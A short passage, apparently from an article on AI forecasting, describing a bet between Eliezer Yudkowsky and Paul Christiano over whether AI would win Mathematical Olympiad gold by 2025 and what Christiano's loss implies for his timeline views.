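The only forecast in the Ledger that has so far proved correct also came from a disagreement of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Paul Christiano bet against him. Christiano's loss is evidence against the slower view he used to hold, but not against the short timeline he holds today.
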